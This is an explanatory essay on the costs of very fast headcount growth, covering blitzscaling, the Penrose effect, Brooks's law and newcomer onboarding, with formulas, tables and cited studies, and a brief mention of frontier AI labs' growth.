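# The Costs of Very Fast Headcount Growth: Blitzscaling and Frontier AI Labs

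## What are blitzscaling and very fast headcount growth?

Some companies double or triple their headcount within a year. The best-known argument for growing that fast comes from Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist who cofounded LinkedIn, and Chris Yeh, an entrepreneur and writer. They call their strategy blitzscaling, which means putting speed of growth ahead of efficiency while nobody yet knows whether the business will work. A company that follows it usually hires faster than it can comfortably train or organise people, and Hoffman and Yeh accept this disorder as necessary to win a market.

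The costs of growing quickly are separate from the costs of being large. Suppose two firms each grow from 1,000 to 3,000 employees, one in a year and the other in ten. Both end up with the costs of size, which include payroll systems, layers of managers and written policies for 3,000 people, as well as the slowness of a large organisation. Only the firm that grew in a year also has the costs of speed, because most of its staff arrived in the past twelve months and outnumber the colleagues who could explain how the firm works.

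### How many people are new?

The headcount growth rate is the change in the number of employees over a period, usually a year, divided by the number at the start of the period. A firm that triples from 1,000 to 3,000 employees has a growth rate of 200%.

A second quantity comes closer to what people inside the firm experience. The newcomer share is the fraction of current staff who joined within the last twelve months, and it follows from the growth rate and the rate at which people leave. Suppose a firm begins the year with N employees and a fraction q of them leaves, so that (1 − q)N remain. If headcount multiplies by G over the year, the firm ends with GN people. Everyone who was not there at the start must have joined since, which gives:

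**newcomer share = 1 − (1 − q)/G**

N has dropped out. A firm of 50 and a firm of 5,000 have the same newcomer share if they grow by the same multiple and lose the same fraction of their people. For a hypothetical firm that loses 10% of its original staff in the year, the formula gives these values:

| Headcount multiplies by | Growth rate | Newcomer share | Newcomers per longer-serving employee |
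|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no growth) | 0% | 10% | 0.1 |
| 1.25 | 25% | 28% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 100% | 55% | 1.2 |
| 3 | 200% | 70% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 300% | 77.5% | 3.4 |

At the same 10% departure rate, the fast firm in the example above finishes its year with 2,100 newcomers and 900 people who have been there longer. The slow firm needs to grow by about 12% a year to reach 3,000 in ten years. It ends its final year with roughly 580 newcomers among its 3,000 staff, or 19%.

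As growth speeds up, the newcomer share in the table's second-to-last column levels off because it can't exceed 100%, while the number of newcomers per longer-serving employee, in the last column, keeps rising in a straight line. If the problem with fast growth is the time that experienced people spend on new ones, the last column is probably the better measure of it.

Departures raise the share of newcomers, just as growth does. A firm that does not grow but loses 55% of its staff every year has the same newcomer share as one that doubles and loses 10%. The formula also leaves out anyone who joined and left within the year, even though they needed training too. The effect compounds over time. If a firm doubles three years running and loses 10% of its longer-serving people each year, only about 9% of its staff at the end have been there for more than three years.

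Real companies have grown faster than that. The leading example in *The Blitzscaling Basics* (Hoffman and Yeh, 2019) is Amazon, which grew from 151 employees in 1996 to 7,600 in 1999. At an even pace, its staff would have multiplied by about 3.7 every year. Even if nobody had left, the 1996 employees would have made up 2% of the company in 1999.

### Where the idea came from

Hoffman told the story of its origin in The Engineering Leadership Podcast's *Blitzscaling* (2019). He was on a stage in London with other people from Silicon Valley, and someone asked them for the region's secret. The stock answer was immigrants, universities, venture capital and a tolerance for failure, but Hoffman reckoned that at least a hundred other places had that culture by then. What seemed different to him was how quickly the Valley's networks brought people and money together and pushed a company to global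 scale. He decided to write a book about it, and to teach a Stanford course first in the hope that the guest speakers would supply most of the contents. (It turned out to be a lot more work than that.)

The course ran in the autumn of 2015. Hoffman's announcement, *CS183C*, lists Yeh, the investor John Lilly and the LinkedIn cofounder Allen Blue as his fellow teachers. The speakers included Sam Altman, then president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, and Elizabeth Holmes, founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, according to Rao (2015) in *Venture capitalist Reid Hoffman to teach Stanford class on 'blitzscaling'*. An interview with Hoffman in Harvard Business Review followed in 2016, and the book in 2018. The publisher Tim O'Reilly notes in *The fundamental problem with Silicon Valley's favorite growth strategy* that the name "blitzscaling" echoes *blitzkrieg*, the German "lightning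 war" of the Second World War.

Just after the course, Hoffman's *Blitzscaling Lessons From Master Yoda* described blitzscaling by its outcome, as rapid, relentless growth that makes a company the first in its market to reach scale. Hoffman and Yeh's *Blitzscaling* (2018) defined it more tightly, as a choice to use a set of techniques for very rapid growth that "prioritize speed over efficiency in an environment of uncertainty".

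*The Blitzscaling Basics* explains blitzscaling by contrasting it with three other ways to grow. In what Hoffman and Yeh call classic startup growth, a young company spends carefully while it is still unsure of its market. In classic scaleup growth, an established company knows its market and invests only where the return is good enough. In fastscaling, an established company that knows its market chooses to waste some money for the sake of speed, and it can work out the cost in advance. In blitzscaling, a company accepts the waste without knowing whether it will pay off.

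In their usual sequence, a company blitzscales only after it has product-market fit, meaning evidence that enough customers want the product as it is, and eases off as the business matures. Scaling in general also begins at product-market fit, if scaling means committing people and money to expanding a business idea rather than testing whether it works.

They justify the gamble by what they call first-scaler advantage. The first company in a market to get big finds it easier to attract employees, investors and customers, who all help it grow further. They argue that where a market has room for only one or two winners, being slow is riskier than being wasteful.

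### The stages, counted in employees

Hoffman and Yeh divide a company's growth into five stages by headcount. In a podcast interview, Young and Profiting's *Reid Hoffman*, Hoffman explained that the number of employees stands in for the size of the whole operation, since almost every business that gains customers ends up needing more people to sell to them and look after them. The table combines the course's description of each stage, which Cummings (2015), in *The Startup Stages in Blitzscaling*, wrote down that December, with the founder's role from an outline of the book, Intent HQ's *What is blitzscaling?*

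| Stage | Employees | The organisation | The founder's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 1–9 | One close team, no specialists | Drives growth in person |
| Tribe | Tens | A full team with a few specialists | Manages the people who drive growth |
| Village | Hundreds | Parallel teams; first HR staff and in-house lawyers | Designs the organisation |
| City | Thousands | Many offices, teams made up of teams | Sets goals and strategy |
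| Nation | Tens of thousands | In effect several companies | Winds blitzscaling down and starts it again in new product lines |

The boundaries are powers of ten, which suggests they were chosen more for convenience than from measurement. The stage names also changed. Before the course began, Rao reported a "household" stage and a "village" of under fifty people.

The stages are defined by size, and some of the advice attached to them would hold at any speed of growth. Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, told the class that as his company grew he had to replace informal one-to-one conversations with formal announcements to everyone. A firm that took twenty years to reach Stripe's size would presumably have to do the same. Other remarks were about speed. Collison also said, in a line Hoffman quotes, that the social groups people belong to "don't typically grow 100% per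 year", and Eric Schmidt of Google told the same class that doubling every year is easy and quadrupling very hard. A firm that quadruples every year goes from village to city in under two years, so it may have to replace its way of working before most of its staff have learned it.

### What blitzscalers are told about hiring

The book has nine "counterintuitive rules". Hoffman gave seven of them in an article that the Chinese state newspaper China Daily reposted as *7 Counterintuitive Rules for Growing Your Business Super-Fast* (2019). Several of the rules directly concern staff.

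Hoffman advises blitzscaling startups to hire "Ms. Right Now" instead of "Ms. Right", meaning someone who suits the company's present stage, and to let that person go when the stage has passed. Startups used to recruit executives from much larger companies because they expected the experience to be useful later. Hoffman thinks this backfires because managing ten people and managing a thousand require different skills.

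Another is to tolerate "bad" management. A company growing 300% a year, he writes, may have to promote people before they are ready and replace them if they fail, and it may reorganise three times in a year. He says PayPal, where he was a senior manager, succeeded despite being badly run. Nobody held career conversations with employees or did any team-building beyond choosing each team's members. He counts this as a strength because people without settled roles found it easier to change direction. But one successful company, chosen by one of its own managers, can't show that the lack of management helped.

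Both parts of this advice raise the newcomer share in the formula. Fast hiring raises G, and replacing managers as each stage passes raises q. Replacing managers also removes people newcomers would otherwise turn to.

A company that blitzscales isn't "as disciplined about hiring", Hoffman says in *Blitzscaling From Startup to Scaleup*, a podcast from his venture capital firm, Greylock. When Uber needed engineers quickly, he told Young and Profiting, it would interview one, make an offer, ask that engineer for the names of the three best people at their current company, and send all three job offers without interviewing them. He conceded that some of them might not work out and some might find it creepy.

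PayPal's early growth shows how fast this can happen. Hoffman said on The Engineering Leadership Podcast that the company had about 35 people, two of them in customer service, when use of its product was growing by 2 to 5% a day. Thousands of complaints piled up, and angry customers dialled extensions at random until the staff turned off their desk phone ringers. PayPal then flew a third of the company to Omaha every weekend to interview applicants in groups of twenty, and within six weeks it had roughly 250 customer service representatives working. If the rest of the company stayed at about 35, nearly nine in ten employees had been there less than two months.

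Hoffman still cares about who gets hired. In a 2017 conversation with him, which Y Combinator published as Pope (2017), *From Startup to Scaleup*, Altman said to look for values first, aptitude second and skills third. He reasoned that people's roles change constantly in a fast-growing company, and that its leaders can't be present for every decision. Hoffman likewise preferred quick learners to people with long experience.

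Another rule is to let fires burn. A blitzscaling company always has more problems than people to deal with them, so it should tackle the problems that could kill it and leave the rest for later. Hoffman gives customer service as an example of what can wait, and he acknowledges that a company in a hurry "might invest less in security".

*Responsible Blitzscaling*, a chapter of Hoffman and Yeh's book, limits the fires a company should leave alone to those that can damage only part of the system, whether that system is the company or the society around it. A danger to the whole system may call for immediate action. Hoffman has also said that a company whose product can kill people should not take blitzscaling's usual risks, naming Theranos, whose founder had spoken to his class. These limits still require people who are short of time, and in many cases new to the job, to decide which fires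 can be left alone.

### Fast hiring without blitzscaling

Blitzscaling is a strategy, and a rapidly growing staff is one of its usual effects. Hoffman and Yeh write that "growth alone is not blitzscaling", and the same is true of hiring. The opening stories of their book show that blitzscaling and rapid staff growth don't always occur together.

In 2011 Airbnb had forty employees and faced Wimdu, a German copy that had hired 400 people and opened twenty offices within weeks of its founding. Airbnb responded by blitzscaling and won, even though Wimdu had a head start in hiring. The other opening story in *Blitzscaling* is about the messaging service WeChat. A team of ten at the Chinese company Tencent built the first version in two months, and WeChat had 100 million users within about sixteen months of the original proposal. *Blitzscaling* presents this as a perfect example of blitzscaling,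 yet Tencent already had more than ten thousand employees, so a team of ten would barely have changed its share of newcomers.

Headcount can also grow very fast without blitzscaling. A firm may double its staff because it has won a large contract, or a public agency because a legislature has given it a new duty, without either taking a gamble. Their new staff are just as unfamiliar with the organization, so either can have the problems of fast growth without having chosen to blitzscale. Evidence about fast hiring is therefore not necessarily evidence about blitzscaling.

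The same caution applies to frontier AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, which train the most capable general AI models. Their staff grew several-fold between 2022 and 2026. Hoffman was a founding investor in OpenAI, which Altman went on to run, but this personal connection doesn't establish that any lab follows the book.

### What newcomers have to learn

Three more terms describe what a large newcomer share strains. Onboarding is the whole process of a new employee learning the job, the tools and whom to ask. It includes the official first week and the months of asking nearby colleagues small questions.

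Norm transmission is the passing of unwritten rules of conduct from existing members to newcomers. These rules might cover how bluntly people may disagree with a manager, or whether they actually read documents before meetings. Companies sometimes try to write such rules down. Hoffman told Young and Profiting that Reed Hastings's "culture deck" at Netflix began that way, after the company looked into why people were leaving and found that they hadn't understood its culture when they joined.

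Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats hazards, especially when safety conflicts with speed. An engineer relies on it when delaying a launch over an odd test result, and so does the manager deciding whether to thank the engineer or overrule the delay. Much of it is unwritten, and newcomers can learn that part only from people who already have it.

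## Why would hiring speed cost anything that size does not?

The people who teach newcomers have limited time. The economist Edith Penrose built a theory of company growth on this point in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). Her view of the firm came from watching managers make decisions at the Hercules Powder Company, an American chemicals maker where she spent the summer of 1954 (Langlois, *Edith Penrose*, 2024).

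### Penrose's limit on the growth rate

Penrose thought of a firm as a group of people with experience of working together. Tan and Mahoney (2007), in *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries*, explain how this limits growth. A firm can't expand sensibly unless managers who know it from the inside at least understand and approve the plans, and it can't hire such managers because nobody outside has that experience. The capable outsiders it can hire become useful only by working with the existing managers, who show them how the firm does things. Much of this is too complicated to write down. The existing managers' time therefore limits how many new managers the firm can absorb in a year.

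Economists call this limit the Penrose effect. It restricts how fast a firm can grow but not how large it can become. When an expansion project ends, the managers who ran it have time again. Problems that once needed thought become routine, and last year's recruits can help train next year's. A firm of 3,000 people has roughly thirty times the mentoring capacity of a firm of 100, so it can keep growing at the same percentage rate.

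If a firm ignores the limit, its managers make mistakes because they are planning and running more than they can handle. They also have less time for mentoring, so fewer recruits become useful managers, and the firm is still short of managers in the next period. Its growth should then slow.

### The cost in mentoring time

A hypothetical example shows the difference that speed makes. Suppose a firm of 100 people triples to 300, nobody leaves, and each newcomer needs a quarter of one veteran's time for a year. A veteran here is anyone who was at the firm when the year began. (Penrose wrote about managers, but the same reasoning works for any job that people learn from colleagues.)

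| Time taken to triple | Growth per year | Mentoring needed in total | Veteran time available in total | Share of veterans' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 200% | 50 person-years | 100 person-years | 50% |
| 2 years | 73.2% | 50 person-years | 273 person-years | 18% |
| 4 years | 31.6% | 50 person-years | 633 person-years | 8% |
| 10 years | 11.6% | 50 person-years | 1,722 person-years | 3% |

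A firm that grows from 100 people to 300 needs the same total amount of mentoring at any speed, since each of the 200 newcomers needs a quarter of a year of someone's time. But a firm that grows more slowly has far more veterans to provide it, because each year's newcomers become mentors the year after. If the firm triples in one year, the original hundred have to do all the mentoring, which takes half their working time.

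The fastest growth rate a firm can support is s/m, where s is the fraction of their time veterans can spare and m is the fraction of one veteran's time each newcomer needs. In the example, veterans who can spare 20% of their time could support growth of 80% a year. If 10% of the original staff leave during the year and the firm replaces them, tripling headcount takes 58% of the remaining veterans' time instead of 50%.

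The quarter is invented, and the real fraction depends heavily on the job. At that rate, PayPal's nearly 250 new customer service representatives would have needed about 62 full-time mentors, but the company had about 35 people. Either the job took much less teaching than that, or the recruits didn't get the teaching they needed.

### Time compression diseconomies

Dierickx and Cool retell a joke in which an American visitor asks a British lord how to get a lawn as magnificent as his. The lord says it takes good soil, good seed, and regular watering and mowing. The visitor thinks this sounds easy, and the lord adds that he must keep it up for five centuries.

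*Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (Dierickx and Cool, 1989) introduced the term "time compression diseconomies" for the extra cost, or lower quality, of building in one year what a firm could build over several. The argument starts from the difference between a flow, which a firm can change at once, and a stock, which it can't. The paper compares know-how to the water in a bathtub, with research spending as the tap and obsolescence as a leak. Likewise, a company can double its hiring budget immediately, but the skills and trust it hopes to get from the new people take time to accumulate.

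Hurrying costs more because of diminishing returns, with time as the fixed input. Suppose spending at a rate r adds f(r) to the stock each year. With diminishing returns, doubling the rate less than doubles what it adds, so f(2r) < 2f(r). A firm that spends twice as fast for half as long therefore spends the same total but adds less to the stock. Dierickx and Cool cite research from the 1960s that found this pattern in R&D, where crash programmes tended to achieve less than slower programmes with the same total budget.

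Their other example is a business student, who may learn less in a one-year MBA than in a two-year one even if the school doubles everything except time. The learner is short of time, and more mentors wouldn't fix that, so this limit could remain even in a firm that had escaped Penrose's limit.

It is hard to tell how much this matters for hiring. Dierickx and Cool don't measure any cost of hiring, and they say explicitly that many kinds of accumulation don't behave this way. They do argue that firm-specific skills and values grow through training and work inside the firm, so a firm can't buy a large amount of them at once. They mainly wanted to explain why rivals struggle to catch up with a leading firm. A blitzscaler could take that as a reason to start early, but it also suggests that money is a poor substitute for time once the company has started.

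### Brooks's law

The best-known warning about adding people quickly comes from Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM. He wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, mainly because newcomers need training and because a bigger team has more communication to do.

A formula on a course page, University of Hawaii's *Mythical Man Month*, keeps them apart. Leaving out a term that doesn't depend on the size of the team, it is:

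**T = E/nᵖ + bn + cn(n − 1)/2**

T is how long the project takes, E is the total work and n is the number of people. The exponent p runs from 0, for work that can't be divided, to 1, for work that divides perfectly. Each person needs b months of training, and each pair of people spends c months communicating.

The number of pairs who may need to talk, n(n − 1)/2, is a cost of size. Ten people make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. A firm that grows from 100 to 300 people goes from 4,950 pairs to 44,850, about nine times as many, whether it takes one year or ten. Firms reduce this cost by dividing people into teams, but they never finish paying it. Training is a cost of speed because it falls away once the newcomers know the job. After that, the firm only has to train replacements. (The formula blurs the distinction a little by charging training for all n people, as if the whole team were new.)

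In the 1980s Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick built a computer simulation of software projects that included both causes. In the standard settings of their book *Software Project Dynamics* (1991), a new hire is about half as productive as an experienced colleague and takes 80 working days on average to become fully productive. Until then, the newcomer takes up about a fifth of an experienced colleague's time.

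With these settings, a newcomer adds 0.5 of an experienced person's output and training them takes 0.2 from the team's output, for a net gain of 0.3 from the first day. Training alone wouldn't make a project later, so the delay must also come from something else, such as extra communication, newcomers' mistakes or work that the team can't divide. Abdel-Hamid and Madnick found that adding people to a late project always made it more expensive but didn't always delay it. Brooks's law held when managers kept adding people until close to the end.

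Unfortunately, managers are likely to want more people late in a project. Abdel-Hamid and Madnick observed that a team usually doesn't know its real progress until the project is about 80% complete and testing has begun (cited in Neimeier, *Dynamics Software Life cycle Model*, 1994). In other runs of the simulation, Abdel-Hamid found that the rates at which staff left, arrived and learned the job could raise a project's cost and duration by as much as 40 to 60% (*A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation*, 1989).

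A simulation can only show what follows from its builders' assumptions. One student exercise, McGill University's *Forrester System Dynamics Modelling of Software Development*, even says in its hints that the result should be Brooks's law.

Records of real projects give Brooks's law less support. QSM, which sells project-estimation software, found that projects with large teams did not take notably longer than average. Extra staff seemed to help small projects a little, but the benefit disappeared at about 100,000 lines of code. On large projects, the damage was mostly to quality and cost. However, QSM compared large teams with small ones, so its findings are weak evidence about the effect of when people joined. McConnell (1999), a software engineer who used to repeat Brooks's law, no longer believed it. He also cited a British study in which about half the managers of badly overrunning projects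 had tried adding staff, so the warning evidently had not deterred them.

### Do firms slow down after growing fast?

Penrose's theory predicts that a firm that grows unusually fast in one period will grow more slowly in the next. Researchers can check this against staff records.

Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues (2026), in *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory*, tested this on 144,705 Dutch firms between 2011 and 2019. They measured organic growth, which excludes staff gained by buying other companies, and compared each firm with its own average. If a firm grew 10 percentage points faster than usual in one year, it grew about 4.4 points slower the next, other things being equal (a coefficient of −0.440). When they included four earlier years together, the coefficients were −0.466 for the most recent year, then −0.130, −0.092 and −0.051. The study they were repeating,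 which covered 11,525 Swedish firms from 1987 to 1996, found a much smaller coefficient of −0.096.

Some of this slowdown is probably an artefact of the method. If a regression compares each year with a firm's average over only a few years, one very good year raises that average and makes the other years look bad, even when growth is random. This is called Nickell bias, and in the simplest case it produces a false coefficient of about −1/T, where T is the number of years of data per firm. The Dutch study has about 4.2 observations per firm and the Swedish one about nine, so the coefficients could be around −0.24 and −0.11 even with no Penrose effect. These estimates are rough because the real regressions include other variables, but a bias of this size would be large enough to explain about half the Dutch result and all of the Swedish one.

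Lockett, Wiklund and Davidsson (2007), in *Re-examining And Extending Penrose's Growth Theory*, had earlier analyzed the Swedish data with a method designed to avoid this bias. Among 6,433 firms that had grown over the decade, they found that past organic growth reduced current growth. But the result was statistically significant only when they limited the data to years in which a firm was growing. Across all years, the estimates were similar in size but too uncertain to rule out zero. The significant result is also harder to trust because they chose the years by the outcome they were trying to explain.

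Even a real slowdown wouldn't show that managers had run out of time, because the firm may have taken its easiest opportunities first. Lockett and colleagues think training costs alone can't explain their result and put more weight on the shortage of new opportunities.

The firms in the Dutch data were also far from blitzscaling. The typical firm had about 13 employees, and average organic growth was under 1% a year. If a shortage of mentors' time were the problem, one would expect the slowdown to get steeper as firms grew faster, but it became slightly less steep.

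Tan and Mahoney came closer to testing Penrose's explanation because they had a measure of how many insiders were available to teach. They studied 118 investments by Japanese manufacturers in American industries and recorded what share of the first American operation's staff were expatriates from Japan, who already knew the parent company. Staff grew by an average of 186% in the first three years after the starting year and 47% in the next three.

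Operations that grew fast early on tended to keep growing fast where that share was high, and to slow down later where it was low. Penrose's argument predicts this. Slowdowns were also more common in unpredictable markets, where managers presumably had to spend more time working out what was going on.

This is probably the best evidence here that the supply of insiders matters, but it is fairly weak. Missing data cut the sample from 324 investments to 118, and the expatriate result became weaker when Tan and Mahoney tested all their explanations together. A parent company may also send more people to places where it already plans to keep expanding.

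Tan and Mahoney described the earlier research as "supportive, but not robust", which still seems about right. Lai (2025) studied 163 semiconductor firms and found that rapid expansion in one period could lead to stagnation in the next, which fits the earlier findings.

### Can a firm get round the limit?

According to Lockett and colleagues, the economist Paul Geroski doubted that the costs of expanding quickly were very high, because they have so little visible effect on company growth rates. The effect may be small because firms have ways of avoiding these costs.

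The most obvious way to reduce the mentoring load is to hire experienced people. An experienced engineer doesn't need to learn engineering, so each newcomer needs less mentoring. If newcomers need half as much in the example above, tripling in a year takes 25% of veterans' time instead of 50%. But they still have to learn how this particular firm makes decisions and whom to ask, so the time saved is likely to be largest in jobs that are much the same everywhere.

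Buying a whole company brings in managers who already know how to work together. In the Swedish study, acquisitions were followed by faster organic growth. In the Dutch study, they were followed by slightly slower organic growth in the first year and faster growth two to four years later. Lucini-Paioni and colleagues suggest that combining two organisations takes up managers' time at first. The effects were small. Over four years, an extra 10 percentage points of growth by acquisition added about 0.2 points to organic growth. Acquisitions may relieve the shortage of managers too late for a firm that needs to grow quickly.

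A firm can also pay outside trainers to teach whatever is general or written down, though they can't teach what only insiders know. If they took over half the mentoring in the example, the burden on veterans would again fall to 25%. Making some veterans full-time trainers may be more efficient than interrupting everyone, but those people then stop doing their old jobs. Established routines also help because they are easier to pass on than personal judgement. Japanese firms with longer experience at home were better at sustaining fast growth in America, and Tan and Mahoney think this is because they had more complete routines to bring with them. None of these measures gives newcomers more time to learn.

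The most direct way to deal with Penrose's limit is to keep spare managers. Lockett and colleagues point out that a firm that hasn't grown as fast as it could may already have some. But to triple in one year without disrupting its work, the firm in the example would need half its veterans' time free before hiring started. It would have to pay for that time without knowing whether the growth would come. To triple again, it would need half the time of all 300 people free. Blitzscaling companies tend instead to run short of people.

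AI may also eventually loosen the limit. Lucini-Paioni and colleagues expect it to help managers solve problems and coordinate work, so they could handle faster growth. They couldn't test this prediction because their data stop in 2019.

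## What happens to onboarding when newcomers are a large share of staff?

People in a fast-growing firm don't stay new for long, because others keep arriving after them. In *The impact of relative tenure on newcomer socialization dynamics* (2004), Keith Rollag called a person's rank in the firm by length of service their "relative tenure". After a year, an employee has low relative tenure in an old, stable firm but high relative tenure in one that has just tripled its staff.

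Rollag surveyed 200 employees of four organisations about their relationships with colleagues. Employees' tenure relative to their colleagues was a significantly better predictor than their actual length of service of who counted as a newcomer, where people stood in the firm's social network and how they gave information to others. This suggests that people turn to whoever has been there longer than most, even if that isn't very long, but the survey covered only four organisations and can't prove that new arrivals cause earlier hires to become guides.

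### How soon does a newcomer become a veteran?

Suppose headcount multiplies by G every year at an even pace, and a fraction q of staff leave each year regardless of how long they have been there. After t years, the people who were already at the firm when a given employee joined make up ((1 − q)/G)ᵗ of the staff. The employee has been there longer than half the staff once this falls to one half, which takes:

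**T = ln 2 / ln(G/(1 − q)) years**

If 10% of staff leave each year, the formula gives these times:

| Headcount multiplies each year by | Months until half the staff are newer |
|---|---|
| 1 (no growth) | 79 |
| 1.25 | 25 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 |

MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Navigate Rapid Growth* describes a Dutch consulting firm that two entrepreneurs founded in 2019 with six friends. They hired nine more people within a year and had 147 employees by the end of 2022. If nobody had left, each of those nine would have been there longer than 130 of their colleagues. In a firm that doesn't grow and loses a tenth of its staff each year, it takes about twenty years to have been there longer than the same share of staff.

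This could be good for newcomers, who spend less time as outsiders. Rollag may have thought so. His Babson College staff page, *Keith Rollag*, lists a 2001 conference paper called *How Fast Growth Promotes Rapid Socialization in Entrepreneurial Firms*, where socialisation means becoming a working member of an organisation. But a person can seem like a veteran to colleagues without having learned the job.

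### How long does it take to learn a job?

Capitano, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *How long are newcomers new in different occupations?*, asked 161 board members of professional associations how long newcomers to their occupation usually take to settle in. The questions covered mastering the tasks, knowing what the role involves and gaining acceptance from colleagues. These are the average answers for four of the 35 occupations, in months:

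| Occupation | Mastering the tasks | Knowing the role | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representative | 4.6 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Lawyer | 29.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Computer or IT analyst | 30.0 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Civil engineer | 52.7 | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Across all the occupations, mastering the tasks took more than 14 months longer than either of the other two. So even in ordinary firms, newcomers usually gain their colleagues' acceptance long before they master the work.

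Fast growth makes this gap matter more. In a firm that triples every year, an IT analyst would have been there longer than half the staff after 7 months, but would need another 23 months to master the job. In a firm that isn't growing, the same analyst would master the job about four years before having been there longer than half the staff. Putting 30 months into the formula gives a threshold of about 19% growth a year, above which IT analysts have been there longer than half their colleagues before they master the job.

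The number of customer service representatives would have to multiply more than fivefold in a year for the same thing to happen. This helps explain how PayPal could hire about 250 of them in six weeks and keep operating. Doing that with engineers would have been much harder.

These figures are rough, since only three to ten experts answered for each occupation. The IT estimate comes from four people whose answers had a standard deviation of 28 months, almost as large as the average. The estimate that paralegals take 64 months to know their role is presumably so high because one of the six experts gave a very high number. Several experts also said that people with experience in the field often settle in faster.

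The differences between kinds of work are probably more reliable. Newcomers took longer to master jobs that needed a wider range of knowledge and skills. They also took longer to understand their role where the work was less structured and left more decisions to them, as seems likely at a young, fast-growing company. If an IT analyst needs six months to understand a role and the company reorganises every four months, as Hoffman says very fast-growing ones may, some analysts may never catch up.

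Newcomers get less accurate explanations when many of their colleagues are also new. In a firm that triples every year, someone who has been there longer than most of the staff may be only seven months into the job. If each person passes on 90% of what they learned correctly (an invented figure), an explanation that has gone through three people is about 73% correct. Recent arrivals may still explain the basics well, because they remember what confused them, but they are less likely to know why the firm does something a certain way or which exceptions matter.

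### Fitting in with colleagues who are also new

Srivastava, Goldberg and Manian (2018), in *Enculturation Trajectories*, analysed 10.24 million internal emails from a mid-sized technology firm. They measured how closely each employee's language matched that of the colleagues they wrote to, and tracked the match over time as a sign of how well the person had adapted to the firm's culture. This method doesn't rely on people's memories and opinions of how newcomers adapt, as surveys do.

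People who adapted quickly at the start were less likely to be dismissed later, but no less likely to resign. Language also changed in different ways among employees who resigned, were dismissed or stayed. The measure also predicted how well people did at the firm. An early failure to fit in may therefore have lasting consequences, although the emails can't establish whether fitting in poorly or doing badly came first. Colleagues may stop confiding in someone who is doing badly, and that person's language may then drift away from theirs.

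The study covers one firm, so it can't show whether people adapt more slowly when a firm is growing fast. The same measure would also be less reliable in a firm that had just tripled its staff, because most of the people a newcomer wrote to could be new as well. Recent hires might quickly learn to write like one another, and so score well on fit, without learning much from longer-serving staff.

Managers can help newcomers from the first day. *Jump-Starting the Socialization Experience* (Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues, 2020) followed 985 new hires at a Fortune 500 technology company through their first year. Those who met their manager on their first day tended to feel accepted sooner. How well new hires settled in early was partly related to how their managers rated them at nine months, and less so at twelve.

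A first-day meeting takes little time, but a manager with ten people starting in the same week may well miss some of these meetings. The study doesn't prove that the meeting itself caused the difference, because managers who hold one may be more attentive in general, or less busy.

### Who catches the mistakes?

New staff are likely to make more mistakes and have more accidents, but this alone doesn't make fast growth more dangerous than slow growth. Suppose a firm grows from 100 people to 300, nobody leaves, and each newcomer makes ten extra mistakes in their first year. The firm will have 2,000 extra mistakes in total whether the growth takes one year or ten.

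Fast hiring causes problems beyond those of ordinary hiring only if newcomers in fast-growing firms each make more mistakes, or their colleagues catch fewer of them. Testing this requires comparing newcomers in fast-growing firms with newcomers in slow-growing ones. Comparing people in their first month with people who have been there for years can't settle it, however large the difference.

Colleagues can be expected to catch fewer mistakes when more of them are new, because newcomers will more often be checking each other's work. If a firm pairs people at random to do and check work, the chance that both are new is the square of the newcomer share. Both people are new in 49% of pairs at a firm that triples in one year, where newcomers are 70% of staff, compared with about 4% at a firm that takes ten years to triple, where they are 19%.

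Instead of pairing people at random, firms can require a veteran to check everything important. But a firm that tripled in a year has few veterans, so the checking either takes up much of their time or becomes hasty. The risk also depends on the job, because customers notice some mistakes within minutes, while others go unnoticed until something fails.

### Choosing people in a hurry

Fast hiring could also lower the quality of new hires. The simplest reason is that a firm with more jobs to fill has to accept a larger fraction of its applicants.

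Imagine a firm that gets 1,000 applicants a year and needs 400 new people. If it hires them over four years, it can take the best 10% of applicants each year. If it hires them all in one year, it has to take the best 40%. The effect on the quality of hires depends on how well the firm's interviews predict performance. Suppose interview scores have a correlation of 0.4 with later performance, and both follow a normal distribution. The average hire would then be better than about 76% of applicants if the firm hired over four years, and about 65% if it hired in one.

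If the rush also made interviews worse, and the correlation fell to 0.2, the fast firm's average hire would be better than only 58% of applicants. Interviews might well get worse, since interviewers are short of time and many are new themselves. Altman's advice to hire for values first is hard to follow if the interviewer joined three months ago and is still learning the firm's values.

However, a fast-growing company may attract many more applicants, as Hoffman and Yeh's idea of first-scaler advantage implies. If the firm in the example got 4,000 applicants in its one year of hiring, it could still take the best 10%. The loss therefore occurs when openings grow faster than the supply of good applicants. A famous company could avoid it for longer than an obscure one, though it would need enough staff to interview all the applicants.

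The examples from blitzscaling companies are weak evidence. Hoffman described Uber offering jobs to engineers it hadn't interviewed. This shows that Uber relaxed its checks, but not that those engineers did worse than the ones it interviewed. A recommendation from a good engineer may be as useful as an interview.

### Does the growth rate itself make a difference?

Most of this research follows individual newcomers, and few studies compare firms that are growing at different speeds. Research on staff turnover is a poor substitute. If a team of 100 loses 10 people and grows to 200, 55% of its staff are new, but it still has 90 veterans. A team of 100 that replaces 55 people has the same share of newcomers but only 45 veterans. The second team has lost far more knowledge, so its problems may have little to do with hiring.

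*Firm growth and the job satisfaction of the startup workforce* (Bort, Wiklund and Yu, 2025) is an exception. Bort, Wiklund and Yu matched the growth records of 263 young American companies with 7,962 reviews on Glassdoor, where employees rate their employers anonymously. They measured satisfaction as the average of five ratings, each out of five, for pay, career opportunities, management, culture and work-life balance. They then compared each company with itself in other years to see how its ratings varied with how fast its staff had grown the year before.

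Satisfaction rose with staff growth up to about 138% a year and then fell. The table shows the satisfaction the model predicts at each growth rate and the share of newcomers that rate would produce if 10% of staff left.

| Staff growth in the previous year | Predicted satisfaction (out of 5) | Newcomer share at the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| −5% | 3.44 | 5% |
| 65% (average) | 3.66 | 45% |
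| 135% | 3.74 | 62% |
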